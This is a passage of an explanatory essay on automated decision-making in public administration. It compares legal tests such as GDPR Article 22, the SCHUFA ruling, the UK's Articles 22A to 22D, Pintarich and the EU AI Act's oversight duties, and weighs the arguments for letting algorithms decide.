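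The available figures don't show which type is most common. Røhl matched ten published case studies to his types. Five contained some full automation, but the three semi-automated types predominated. The Swedish National Audit Office estimated that thirteen national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, of which 121 million, or 88%, were fully automated. These findings are compatible, since researchers may prefer to study systems in which officials still have an interesting role, while a few routine programs produce very large numbers of decisions. The Swedish figure also leaves out decisions made without automation, so it can't show what share of all public decisions software makes.

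Some evidence suggests that the degree of automation matters to the people who run these systems. In *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2023) interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration about the risks and opportunities of automated decisions. Most of those they named appeared to depend on the degree of automation rather than the technique, although some concerns were specific to techniques such as unsupervised machine learning, in which software looks for patterns without labelled examples. These findings reflect officials' views, not measured effects on claimants. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) instead sorts systems by technique and links each kind to different risks.

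In that article, Røhl described the scale in only three steps: software that presents data, software that also suggests decisions, and full automation. His six types are useful for examining one office closely, but he didn't need all of them to report what his interviewees had said.

### A spreadsheet in New York

In 2018, New York City convened an Automated Decision System Task Force, with members from universities, industry, civil society and city agencies, to recommend how the city should use and govern such systems. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, report that the task force spent its first several months failing to agree on how broadly to define them. For example, it questioned whether using an Excel spreadsheet, at the low end of the scale of automation, qualified as an automated decision system.

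The scale explains why this was difficult. A spreadsheet that adds up the woman's wages and her son's does little more than a calculator. If someone adds a formula that shows "refuse" whenever the total exceeds €2,000, the spreadsheet recommends decisions and belongs to type D. If staff then copy the results into their letters without looking at the claims, it belongs to type E, even though the software hasn't changed.

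The answer to the panel's question therefore depends on what the office does with the spreadsheet. A researcher can work with this answer, but it is awkward for a city that has to tell thousands of employees which files to report. A rule that covers every file with a formula would give the city too many harmless spreadsheets to review, while one that exempts all spreadsheets would let an agency avoid scrutiny by putting its scoring model in Excel.

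Levy and colleagues also attribute the deadlock to the city's reluctance to give the panel data on systems already in use, which left the members arguing in the abstract. If they had seen a list of real spreadsheets, they might have quickly agreed on most of them. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against broad definitions than it first appears. Levy and colleagues use a broad definition in their own research, covering machine learning and explicitly programmed rules that "inform or execute" government actions, which would include the spreadsheet with the refusal formula.

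### Where duties begin

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as the Treasury Board issued it in 2019, defines an automated decision system broadly, as any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. A department therefore can't exempt a system from the rules merely because an official signs the decision letters.

The amount of human involvement required depends on what is at stake. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels, from level I for brief and reversible effects to level IV for irreversible and perpetual ones. In the 2019 text, systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

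If the city in the example adopted this scheme, the automation allowed would depend largely on how it rated the loss of housing benefit. A delayed payment is easy to remedy, so the city might choose level II and let the software refuse claims. An eviction is much harder to undo, which would point to level III and rule out types E and F. The directive thus treats automation as a matter of degree but still draws a sharp line, based on the harm a decision can do rather than on anything in the scale itself.

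The line between human and automated decisions can be misleading, because an official who approves refusals without reading them still formally makes each final decision. Some legal tests therefore depend on whether the person's involvement is meaningful.

A scale helps more with choosing between duties than with deciding when they begin to apply. Under type B, the woman mainly needs to see the data and correct them, because the register records that her son lives with her but not that he is looking for a flat. Under type D, knowing that the official began with a recommendation to refuse would also help her. Under type E, she needs the rule and somebody with the power to make an exception to it. A legislature could write a different duty for each type, but it would still have to decide whether a mistaken entry on an official's screen is serious enough to give her any rights.

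## The view that the test is meaningful human involvement

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a claimant can find out what an office holds about her and have errors corrected, whether a person or an algorithm decides her claim. She gains further rights if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. On the view behind those further rights, meaningful human involvement is the test of whether an algorithm supported the official's decision or replaced it.

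While a researcher can place a tool halfway along a scale, a judge has to decide yes or no whether the office owed the claimant a review by a person, and an office planning a new system needs to know the answer beforehand. The argument for drawing the line at human involvement is that an official can learn things the software has no field for. In the housing-benefit example, the software counted the wages of a son who was only staying until he found a flat. An official could have asked about him. If nobody did, the claimant needs a later review by someone who will listen to her and can change the result.

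The idea goes back at least to 1978, when a French law barred public bodies and firms from basing a decision about someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile. The law was stricter with courts. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. Its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice divided this into three conditions, all of which must hold.

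There must be a decision, a term the GDPR doesn't define. The CJEU reads it broadly enough to include the automatic rejection of an online credit application and even the calculation of a credit score. On this reading, a step before the end of a procedure can qualify if it affects the person enough, although administrative lawyers often reserve the word for the act that ends the procedure.

The decision must rest solely on automated processing. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that reject a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude every case in which an official clicked a button. Under the guidelines, a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, the speeding fines that an officer approves unread are still solely automated.

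The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. This is easy to show for a fine or a refused benefit, but harder for steps before a decision, such as a request for three extra documents, which is trivial for one family and enough to make another give up.

Some public decisions fall outside Article 22. It protects only individuals, so a firm that loses a permit can't rely on it. A separate EU directive covers the police and criminal justice, so the article doesn't apply to software that directs burglary patrols.

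If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU calls this a prohibition in principle, which binds the authority even if the person never objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Public bodies mostly need the second, and the GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

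A law that authorises automation must also protect the people affected. According to the CJEU, they must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The authority must use suitable statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low, prevent discrimination and give people meaningful information about the logic involved. A parliament could therefore let software refuse the woman housing benefit overnight, provided she could then get an official to consider why her son was at her address.

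### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will repay their loans. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

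The Home Office had defended its visa tool in much the same way. SCHUFA's defence failed. The Wiesbaden administrative court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself a decision, because the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, even though it knew how the score was calculated. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't have that information. The judges therefore placed the duties on SCHUFA and left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception.

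A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. Oddly, the same score could therefore be a decision when sent to a bank that follows it and mere information when sent to a bank that investigates further, although SCHUFA did the same thing both times.

The finding about refusals is compatible with real review. If a score is very accurate, even an official who examines every file will agree with it most of the time. The CJEU's test concerns how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score, and agreement is only evidence of that. The British visa tool would be a harder case than SCHUFA, because officials refused some groups more often but still granted many of their applications.

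### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Part of the CJEU's reasoning depended on one organisation scoring and another deciding, but public bodies often do both. For example, the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as their age, sex, education, health and previous jobs. The software sorted them into groups with high, medium and low chances to guide what help they received, with costly training intended mainly for the middle group. Advisers could move a jobseeker to a different group.

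The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, with effect from the following January, because it found no sufficient legal basis. The AMS appealed, and that December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition because advisers had the final say. The authority appealed in turn, and on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set the lower court's judgment aside. It held that if the calculated chances were decisive for how advisers treated jobseekers, the calculation would itself be an automated decision, and the AMS would need a law that authorised it and protected the people affected. The lower court hadn't established how much the advisers relied on the result, so the judges sent the case back.

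This extends the SCHUFA ruling to a single public body. The information gap that troubled the CJEU doesn't arise here, because the AMS knows both how it calculates the chances and how its advisers use them. But there is still the concern that an authority could escape Article 22 by calling its calculation a preparatory step.

It is no longer enough for an employment office to write in a manual that the adviser decides. A court would want to know how long advisers have for each jobseeker, how often they change the group, and whether they have to justify changing it but not keeping it. These are sensible things to examine, but the authority intervened before the planned nationwide launch, when there was little everyday practice to examine.

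### The British version since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the test in the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

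The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, describes a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British council no longer has to fit an automated refusal into one of three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell the claimant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

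Stricter rules remain for especially sensitive data, such as information about health. An organisation that uses such data for a solely automated decision needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. If the council's software took a claimant's disability into account, the council would largely be back under the old rules, which prohibited such decisions unless an exception applied.

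The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out how the regulator reads the new articles. It was published as draft guidance on 31 March and was still a draft in mid-June, after the consultation ended on 29 May. According to Inside Privacy, it requires active involvement by people trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the software isn't enough, because designers finish their work before anyone applies. By this test, the city did not decide the woman's claim when it adopted its rule about registered addresses.

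But the draft also excludes systems that merely apply rules a person has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type, on the grounds that they don't take "decisions". If the ICO applied this to benefits, the city's rule would not count as human involvement in the refusal, but because the rule existed, the refusal would not count as a decision either. The woman would lose the safeguards because the refusal was completely automatic. Payment cards are very different from housing claims, and the ICO may not intend this result, but a final version should rule it out.

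The draft is more helpful on effects that vary between people. An automatic freeze on a bank account can be a minor nuisance for one customer and a disaster for another, so the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart. A council that delays housing benefit would have good reason to apply them to everyone too, since it rarely knows which tenants have savings.

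### An amendment the Council deleted

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February for negotiations between the member states, reproduces the proposed wording. The proposal would replace the right at the start of the article with a statement that a significant decision may be solely automated only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would also cover decisions that a person could have taken just as well.

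The change to contracts would have helped banks and insurers most. On a strict reading, a bank that could employ people to assess loans can't claim that it needs software for this. The amendment would have ruled out that reading. A housing office relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the amendment would not have changed. Replacing the right with a conditional permission would also have changed less than it seems to, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

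The member states' draft removed the amendment. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the deletion and recommended that negotiators reject any attempt to reopen Article 22. EDRi campaigns against the Omnibus, but its account is consistent with the later documents. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes still in the draft, from breach notifications to scientific research, and none concerned Article 22.

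The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The GDPR changes described in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* don't include a change to Article 22 either. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the amendment could still return. Until the EU adopts a change, the 2016 wording applies.

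### A tax letter in Australia

An Australian case shows what can happen when the law recognises a decision only if a person made it. In 2014 Stephen Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. An official entered some details into a template, and the system produced a letter offering to settle the debt, apparently including the interest, for about A$839,000. He paid on time, but the tax office then claimed that he still owed interest and that it had never decided to waive any.

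In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that the official hadn't reached. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that the law had to adapt to automated systems, and that an authority shouldn't be able to go back on what looked like a decision because of what an official had or hadn't thought.

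Article 22 gives citizens more protection when no person is involved, but in *Pintarich* the absence of a person meant that the taxpayer had no decision to hold the tax office to. The same reasoning could make an unfavourable result harder to challenge, because Australian courts review many administrative acts only if they are decisions. Australia's Parliament has dealt with this in some fields, including social security, where the law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the decision of the responsible official.

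The majority's position is more reasonable than it sounds, because the official had made a mistake with a template, and treating the letter as binding would have meant giving up a large public claim because of a clerical error. But the taxpayer couldn't have known about the mistake, and he had done what the letter asked.

### Discretion in Germany and influence in the United States

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act bars fully automated administrative acts where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment. The rule depends on the type of decision, so a legislator can apply it before anyone builds a system, without guessing how officials will behave.

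The test doesn't exclude every decision that calls for judgement. A term such as "household" can be vague and still leave the authority no margin, if the courts decide for themselves what it means. Section 35a would then allow software to decide whether the son belonged to the household, provided that another provision permitted it. A different section of the same statute requires an authority that uses automation to take account of relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. If the woman wrote that her son was a guest, the office couldn't ignore this just because the form had no box for it.

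The American federal government's test is how much an AI system's output influences a decision. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

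An agency can't avoid these duties just by having an official sign the decision. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but "a principal basis" seems easier to satisfy than "solely", since a decision can have more than one important basis. The test is no more precise, though, because a fraud score may be the principal basis for an investigator's visit and a minor one for the refusal that follows.

The tests come apart when applied to the same housing claim.

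| Test | An official approves the software's refusal unread | The software refuses alone, by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the office needs an exception | Solely automated, so the office needs an exception |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The safeguards apply | The safeguards apply, unless the ICO excludes such rules |
| Australia, *Pintarich* | There may be no decision | There is probably no decision, unless a statute provides otherwise |
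| Germany, section 35a | Arguably not fully automated, so outside the section | Lawful only with legal permission and without discretion |
| US, M-25-21 | The extra duties apply if the software is AI | Probably no extra duties, because a fixed rule isn't AI |

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight separately from the question of who decides. It classifies as high-risk many systems that public authorities use, including those that assess claims for essential benefits or help officials examine visa applications. Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output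 even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties apply both to software that only recommends and to software that decides. They generally don't require a person to approve each result, so they don't prohibit full automation. A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless two people have checked it separately, although the Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

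The Act still contains a threshold, because a system in one of the listed fields isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This could have revived the defence that SCHUFA lost, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a benefit office couldn't use it for a model that scored claimants. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the woman whose claim failed under a fixed rule would have to rely on Article 22 for protection.

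The oversight duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the AI part of its simplification package, adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and visas, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

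### Reviewers who only approve

A threshold gives an authority a reason to stay just below it. If a council can't lawfully automate refusals but can use an algorithm to recommend them to an official, the cheapest option is to have the official approve them quickly. The council keeps most of the savings, and the claimant gets an official's signature instead of a right to human intervention.

Some evidence suggests that organisations do describe their systems this way, whether or not they mean to avoid the law. The ICO talked to more than thirty employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as decision support, although the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical, and the findings concern recruitment, not benefits. But councils have the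 same incentive, and one with a large backlog may feel it more strongly.

Defenders of the test can reply that it was designed to catch this. The 2018 guidelines and the ICO's draft both exclude token review, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it pointless to call a decisive score "preparation". On this view, the employers broke the rule, and the remedy is to enforce it. That is a fair reading of the law, but enforcement is difficult because approval records show little and the claimant sees only the letter.

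The British reform may reduce an authority's incentive to pretend that a person decides, because it makes full automation lawful with safeguards. The authority could admit that software refuses the claims and have its reviewers spend their time on people who object. But a claimant who doesn't object, because she doesn't understand the refusal or assumes that the computer must be right, was better off under a rule that required someone to look at her claim first.

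### How much involvement is enough

The other objection is that authorities can't tell when human involvement is meaningful. The official with ninety housing claims a day and five minutes for each has the power to reject a recommendation and the training to recognise a bad one. She reads the file, but she has no time to phone anyone about a son. Her involvement is meaningful if considering "all the relevant data" means considering the data in the file, but not if it means considering the facts that would settle the claim.

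Her approval record can't settle whether her involvement is meaningful either. A legislator could set a minimum review time or a required rate of overrides, but officials would soon adjust their behavior to meet the target. An official who had to reject five recommendations a day would find five to reject, including some that were right. Finding out how reviewers behave in practice requires evidence, which a definition can't provide.

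A test that is hard to evade probably has to be somewhat vague. A rule that counted any signature as meaningful involvement would be clear but almost useless. Canada's directive avoids part of the problem by basing its duties on how much harm a decision can do, and the German rule avoids it by using the law that officials apply as its test. But Canada requires human involvement in the most serious decisions, so it also has to deal with officials who sign without reading.

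The test also misses harm that occurs while officials are fully involved. If a risk score directs extra scrutiny at one group, as the British visa tool did, more attentive officials won't correct the imbalance. Even if an official made each refusal and can explain it, Article 22 may not protect the people refused unless a court accepts that the selection itself significantly affected them.

Where the line does matter, the dispute often depends on who has to prove what. A claimant can't show that an official approved her refusal in ten seconds. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU repeated that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. A court could build on this and require the authority to show what its officials do with a recommendation. An office that had never measured this would struggle to show it, even if its officials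 were conscientious.

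## The case for letting algorithms decide

An office that has never measured how its officials use recommendations probably doesn't know how well they decide without them either. Defenders of replacing officials with software start from this lack of evidence. They think that critics hold software to a standard no official meets, and that claimants would do better in some decisions if no official took part.

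### Officials as they are

The American law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-author Alicia Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that software only has to be better than the people who do the same task now, not perfect. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they describe human judgement as an algorithm too, one that runs through the brain and office procedures and is far from transparent.

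Supporters of algorithmic decisions have plenty of evidence that human officials are flawed. People tire, can keep only a few variables in mind, and look for information that confirms what they already believe. American judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. Results differ markedly among the officials who process disability benefits. Groups often exaggerate a bias that their members share, and members may hide their doubts to preserve agreement. Coglianese and Lai conclude that such limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools".

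Coglianese and Lai's argument goes too far, because a list of human failings can't show how software would handle the same decisions. Two of their examples, the Challenger explosion and the Bay of Pigs invasion, resulted from one-off decisions with few comparable cases to learn from, and they don't claim that AI would have prevented them. Their argument is stronger for repeated tasks with results that can be scored, such as choosing which factories to inspect for water pollution. Bail decisions are another example. An algorithm outperformed judges in a simulation, which *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) attributes partly to judges doing poorly with the highest-risk defendants.

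Coglianese and Lai also set four conditions for automating a decision with machine learning. The agency needs the money, staff and computing power to build and maintain the system. It must be able to state the goal with mathematical precision. It needs digital data on many past cases. Those cases must also resemble future ones. For example, a model trained on data from ordinary years would have forecast employment badly during the pandemic.

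An agency that meets all four still has to show an improvement. Coglianese and Lai suggest running the software alongside officials for a while to compare the results, then continuing to check it before the agency loses the staff who could take the work back. How much accuracy an agency can give up to save money depends on the task. A postal service might accept a few more missorted letters, but nobody should accept more missed safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

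Coglianese and Lai see no general obstacle in American law to letting algorithms decide. Courts determine how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interests, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Software that made fewer mistakes at a lower cost would reduce both the risk and the burden, and they think due process might eventually require an agency to use it.

### The same file on different desks

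Inconsistency is the failing that software seems best suited to fix. In their book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variability in judgements. If a disability claim would succeed with one judge and fail with another, the result depends on the chance of which judge hears it. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein describes several sources of noise. Some judges are stricter than others overall. Some are strict about depression and lenient about chronic pain, while others are the reverse. The same judge may also be harsher when tired.

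Judgements of the same case can differ widely. A podcast from the University of Chicago describes a 1981 study in which about 200 judges unanimously chose prison in only three of 16 hypothetical cases. In one case the average term was 8.5 years, but the harshest judge chose life. Managers tend not to notice such variation. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* cites the book's example of insurance executives who expected their underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%, when the figure was closer to 55%.

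The argument for reducing noise rests on a formula:

**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose the right childcare supplement for one family is €500 a month, and four officials assess the same file.

| | Award | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | €450 | −50 | 2,500 |
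| Second official | €510 | +10 | 100 |
| Third official | €530 | +30 | 900 |
| Fourth official | €590 | +90 | 8,100 |
| Average | €520 | +20 | 2,900 |

The bias is 20, and its square is 400. The awards differ from their own average by 70, 10, 10 and 70. The squares of those differences average 2,500, and the noise is the square root of that, 50. Adding 400 and 2,500 gives the mean squared error of 2,900.

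Suppose software awards €530 every time. Its bias is €30, which is worse than the officials', but it has no noise, so its mean squared error is 900. An algorithm can therefore be more biased than the officials it replaces and still make smaller errors overall. But software that always awarded €440 would do worse than the officials, with a mean squared error of 3,600.

The city could also remove noise without software. If all four officials assessed every file and the city paid the average of €520, the squared error would be only 400, but the city would pay for four assessments instead of one. An algorithm removes noise for less money, which is much of the case for using it.

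Kahneman would use a rule or an algorithm only where the judgement is relatively simple, as when doctors score a newborn's health with a checklist. For judges and underwriters he prefers "decision hygiene", in which people assess each aspect of a case separately before they form an overall view. But American judges resisted the sentencing guidelines introduced in 1984. Kahneman says that after the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its previous level and the judges were happier. A defender of replacing human judgement could reasonably conclude that officials won't keep up such discipline voluntarily.

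Sunstein claims that algorithms give the same answer every time. This is true of coded rules and of models that nobody retrains, but language models can give different answers about the same file.

### Meehl and the experts

The idea that a formula can beat an expert is much older than these systems, and researchers were already testing it on parole in the 1920s. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared expert judgment with equations as ways of combining information about a person. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl reviewed twenty studies, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and found that the statistical methods consistently did better, but clinical psychologists didn't believe him.

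Later reviews mostly supported him. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, considered 136 studies and found that the formula almost always matched or beat the expert. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, the formula did better in 63 of the studies, the expert did better in 8, and the results were similar in 65. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that found a small but consistent advantage of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

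Experts did about as well as formulas in nearly half of the studies. That result still supports the case for replacing experts, because a formula that only matches an expert usually costs less.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) offers a less flattering explanation of Meehl's result. His comparisons need a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Under those conditions the formula wins almost by definition, because the scoring rule determines the best procedure. Suppose that 30 of 100 past parolees with the same record reoffended, and the score is the number of correct predictions. A formula that predicts "won't reoffend" for everyone with that record gets 70 right. A parole officer can beat it only by predicting that certain people will reoffend and being right about more than half of them, but she cannot tell from the record which people to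 choose.

The result is still not trivial, since many experts believed they could tell, but it applies only to decisions that an office can score in this way, such as predicting whether someone will miss a court date. It is a poor guide to deciding how much a family's childcare should reasonably cost.

### Huq's right to a better machine

If software decides better than people do, a legal right to a human decision may leave people with worse decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the possible justifications for such a right, which exists in Article 22 of the GDPR, and finds that none supports it in general. He limits his argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has enough past data on, such as welfare and bail decisions.

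He thinks machine learning often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks either could do. He mentions Flint, Michigan, where residents pressured the city into giving up an effective tool for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human choices and found far fewer defective pipes. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) discusses this preference for human decision-makers, which people hold even though algorithms generally do better.

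Huq also doubts that only a person can give reasons. He points out that police stops and many court rulings come without reasons, and that an algorithm's designers have reasons for the data and the goal they choose. This reply is weaker, because the designers' reasons may explain to the woman in the housing-benefit example why the housing office counts everyone at an address, but not why her son isn't a guest.

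Huq is more careful in answering the complaint that algorithms judge people by their group. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room can sensibly bet that it is blue now, but would make the same bet if it weren't. A friend who looks at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because her belief depends on the actual colour. Huq accepts the first kind of evidence for predictions, but it has a drawback when used to decide whether someone did something wrong. If software penalises a claimant because people like her usually hide income, she gets the same penalty whether or not she hid any, so the penalty gives her no reason to be honest. He doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision, partly because the state mostly uses machine learning for predictions.

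Instead, he tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and should comply with due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means that scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims with a fraud score of 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. Coglianese quotes him in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* as saying that people are due "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". Huq adds that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find it less humiliating to deal with a machine than to have a stranger assess their failings.

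In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq warns that individual appeals can make a system less accurate. If mainly wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades, and some of them win, the number of wrong grades rises. He therefore wants reviewers to examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

A case in his own article shows the limits of this. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and kept her from getting federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. An audit might have found the check accurate overall and left her without help.

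### Paying people who never applied

Besides accuracy, algorithms can offer speed, which matters because a correct decision can come too late. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Coglianese and Lai cite the American tax authority, which estimated in early 2022 that as many as 35 million returns from the previous year were still waiting. It planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear the backlog. Software could process many such returns as they arrived, and each additional return would cost almost nothing.

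A low cost per decision also lets governments pay benefits without an application. A city that holds the population register and up-to-date wage records could search them every month for households below the income limit and pay those that qualify. Officials couldn't reassess every household that often. This would most help people who don't know about the benefit, can't manage the form or are ashamed to ask.

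But the woman with the son on her sofa would get nothing, because the register puts the household over the limit, and she would have no refusal to appeal against. The city would have to keep the ordinary application open for people the search missed, and tell them about it. With that safeguard, this is one of the more attractive uses of full automation, because the software only grants benefits, so most mistakes cost the public money instead of leaving a family without money for rent.

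### Agreeing on what counts as a good decision

All of these gains depend on a measurable goal. In the childcare example, the right award was €500 by assumption, but a statute that refers to "reasonable" costs doesn't give a figure, and the four officials may have disagreed about what was reasonable. If only their judgement determines the amount, software can make the awards consistent, but nobody can show that it makes them more accurate.

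The formula also counts €60 too little as no worse than €60 too much, although the shortfall could leave a family unable to pay its childminder. Sunstein recognises the problem. He would accept software that paid a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, and reject software that paid ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. Most real choices lie between these extremes, and statistics can't determine how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment. Huq goes further and argues that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, adding that few issues in public law have only one goal.

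The defenders' best reply is that officials make these trade-offs too, without ever stating them. Coglianese and Lai argue that stating a goal mathematically makes government more accountable, because everyone can see what the agency is aiming at. This is persuasive if the legislature has set the priorities. If it hasn't, whoever configures the software makes the choice, so Coglianese and Lai say that agencies need enough direction from statutes and input from the public. Language models have since somewhat reduced the need for such precise direction, because they can be instructed to allow "reasonable" costs, but the office would still need agreed answers to test the model against.

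### One mistake in every case

Software that applies the same rules every time also repeats its mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 housing claims for various reasons, while a program wrongly refuses only 500, all from households in which a relative has recently registered. The program is more accurate overall but much worse for these families. Under the old system, some of them would have found a sympathetic official, perhaps at the second attempt, but the program refuses them every time. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly applied one faulty method of averaging income to a great many welfare recipients.

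Coglianese and Lai reply that a shared error is easier to correct. An engineer can fix all 500 refusals by changing one rule, whereas retraining hundreds of officials is expensive and may not work. Sunstein makes a similar case about discrimination in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). He accepts that algorithms can perpetuate it if their data or the outcome they predict reflects it, but thinks well-built ones could do a lot to reduce it. Huq adds that people also distribute their errors unfairly, and make more of them than algorithms do.

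These replies are right about repair, but somebody has to find the mistake first. Each of the 500 families sees only its own letter. The office could find the pattern by reviewing a random sample of refusals and asking the families about their circumstances, but that takes officials' time, and a defender of replacement has to subtract the cost of that time from the savings.

### Differences that no one coded

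Equal treatment means treating like cases alike, so it matters who decides which cases are alike. The housing software does not distinguish a household whose son is staying for a month from one whose son has lived there for years. The privacy scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision.

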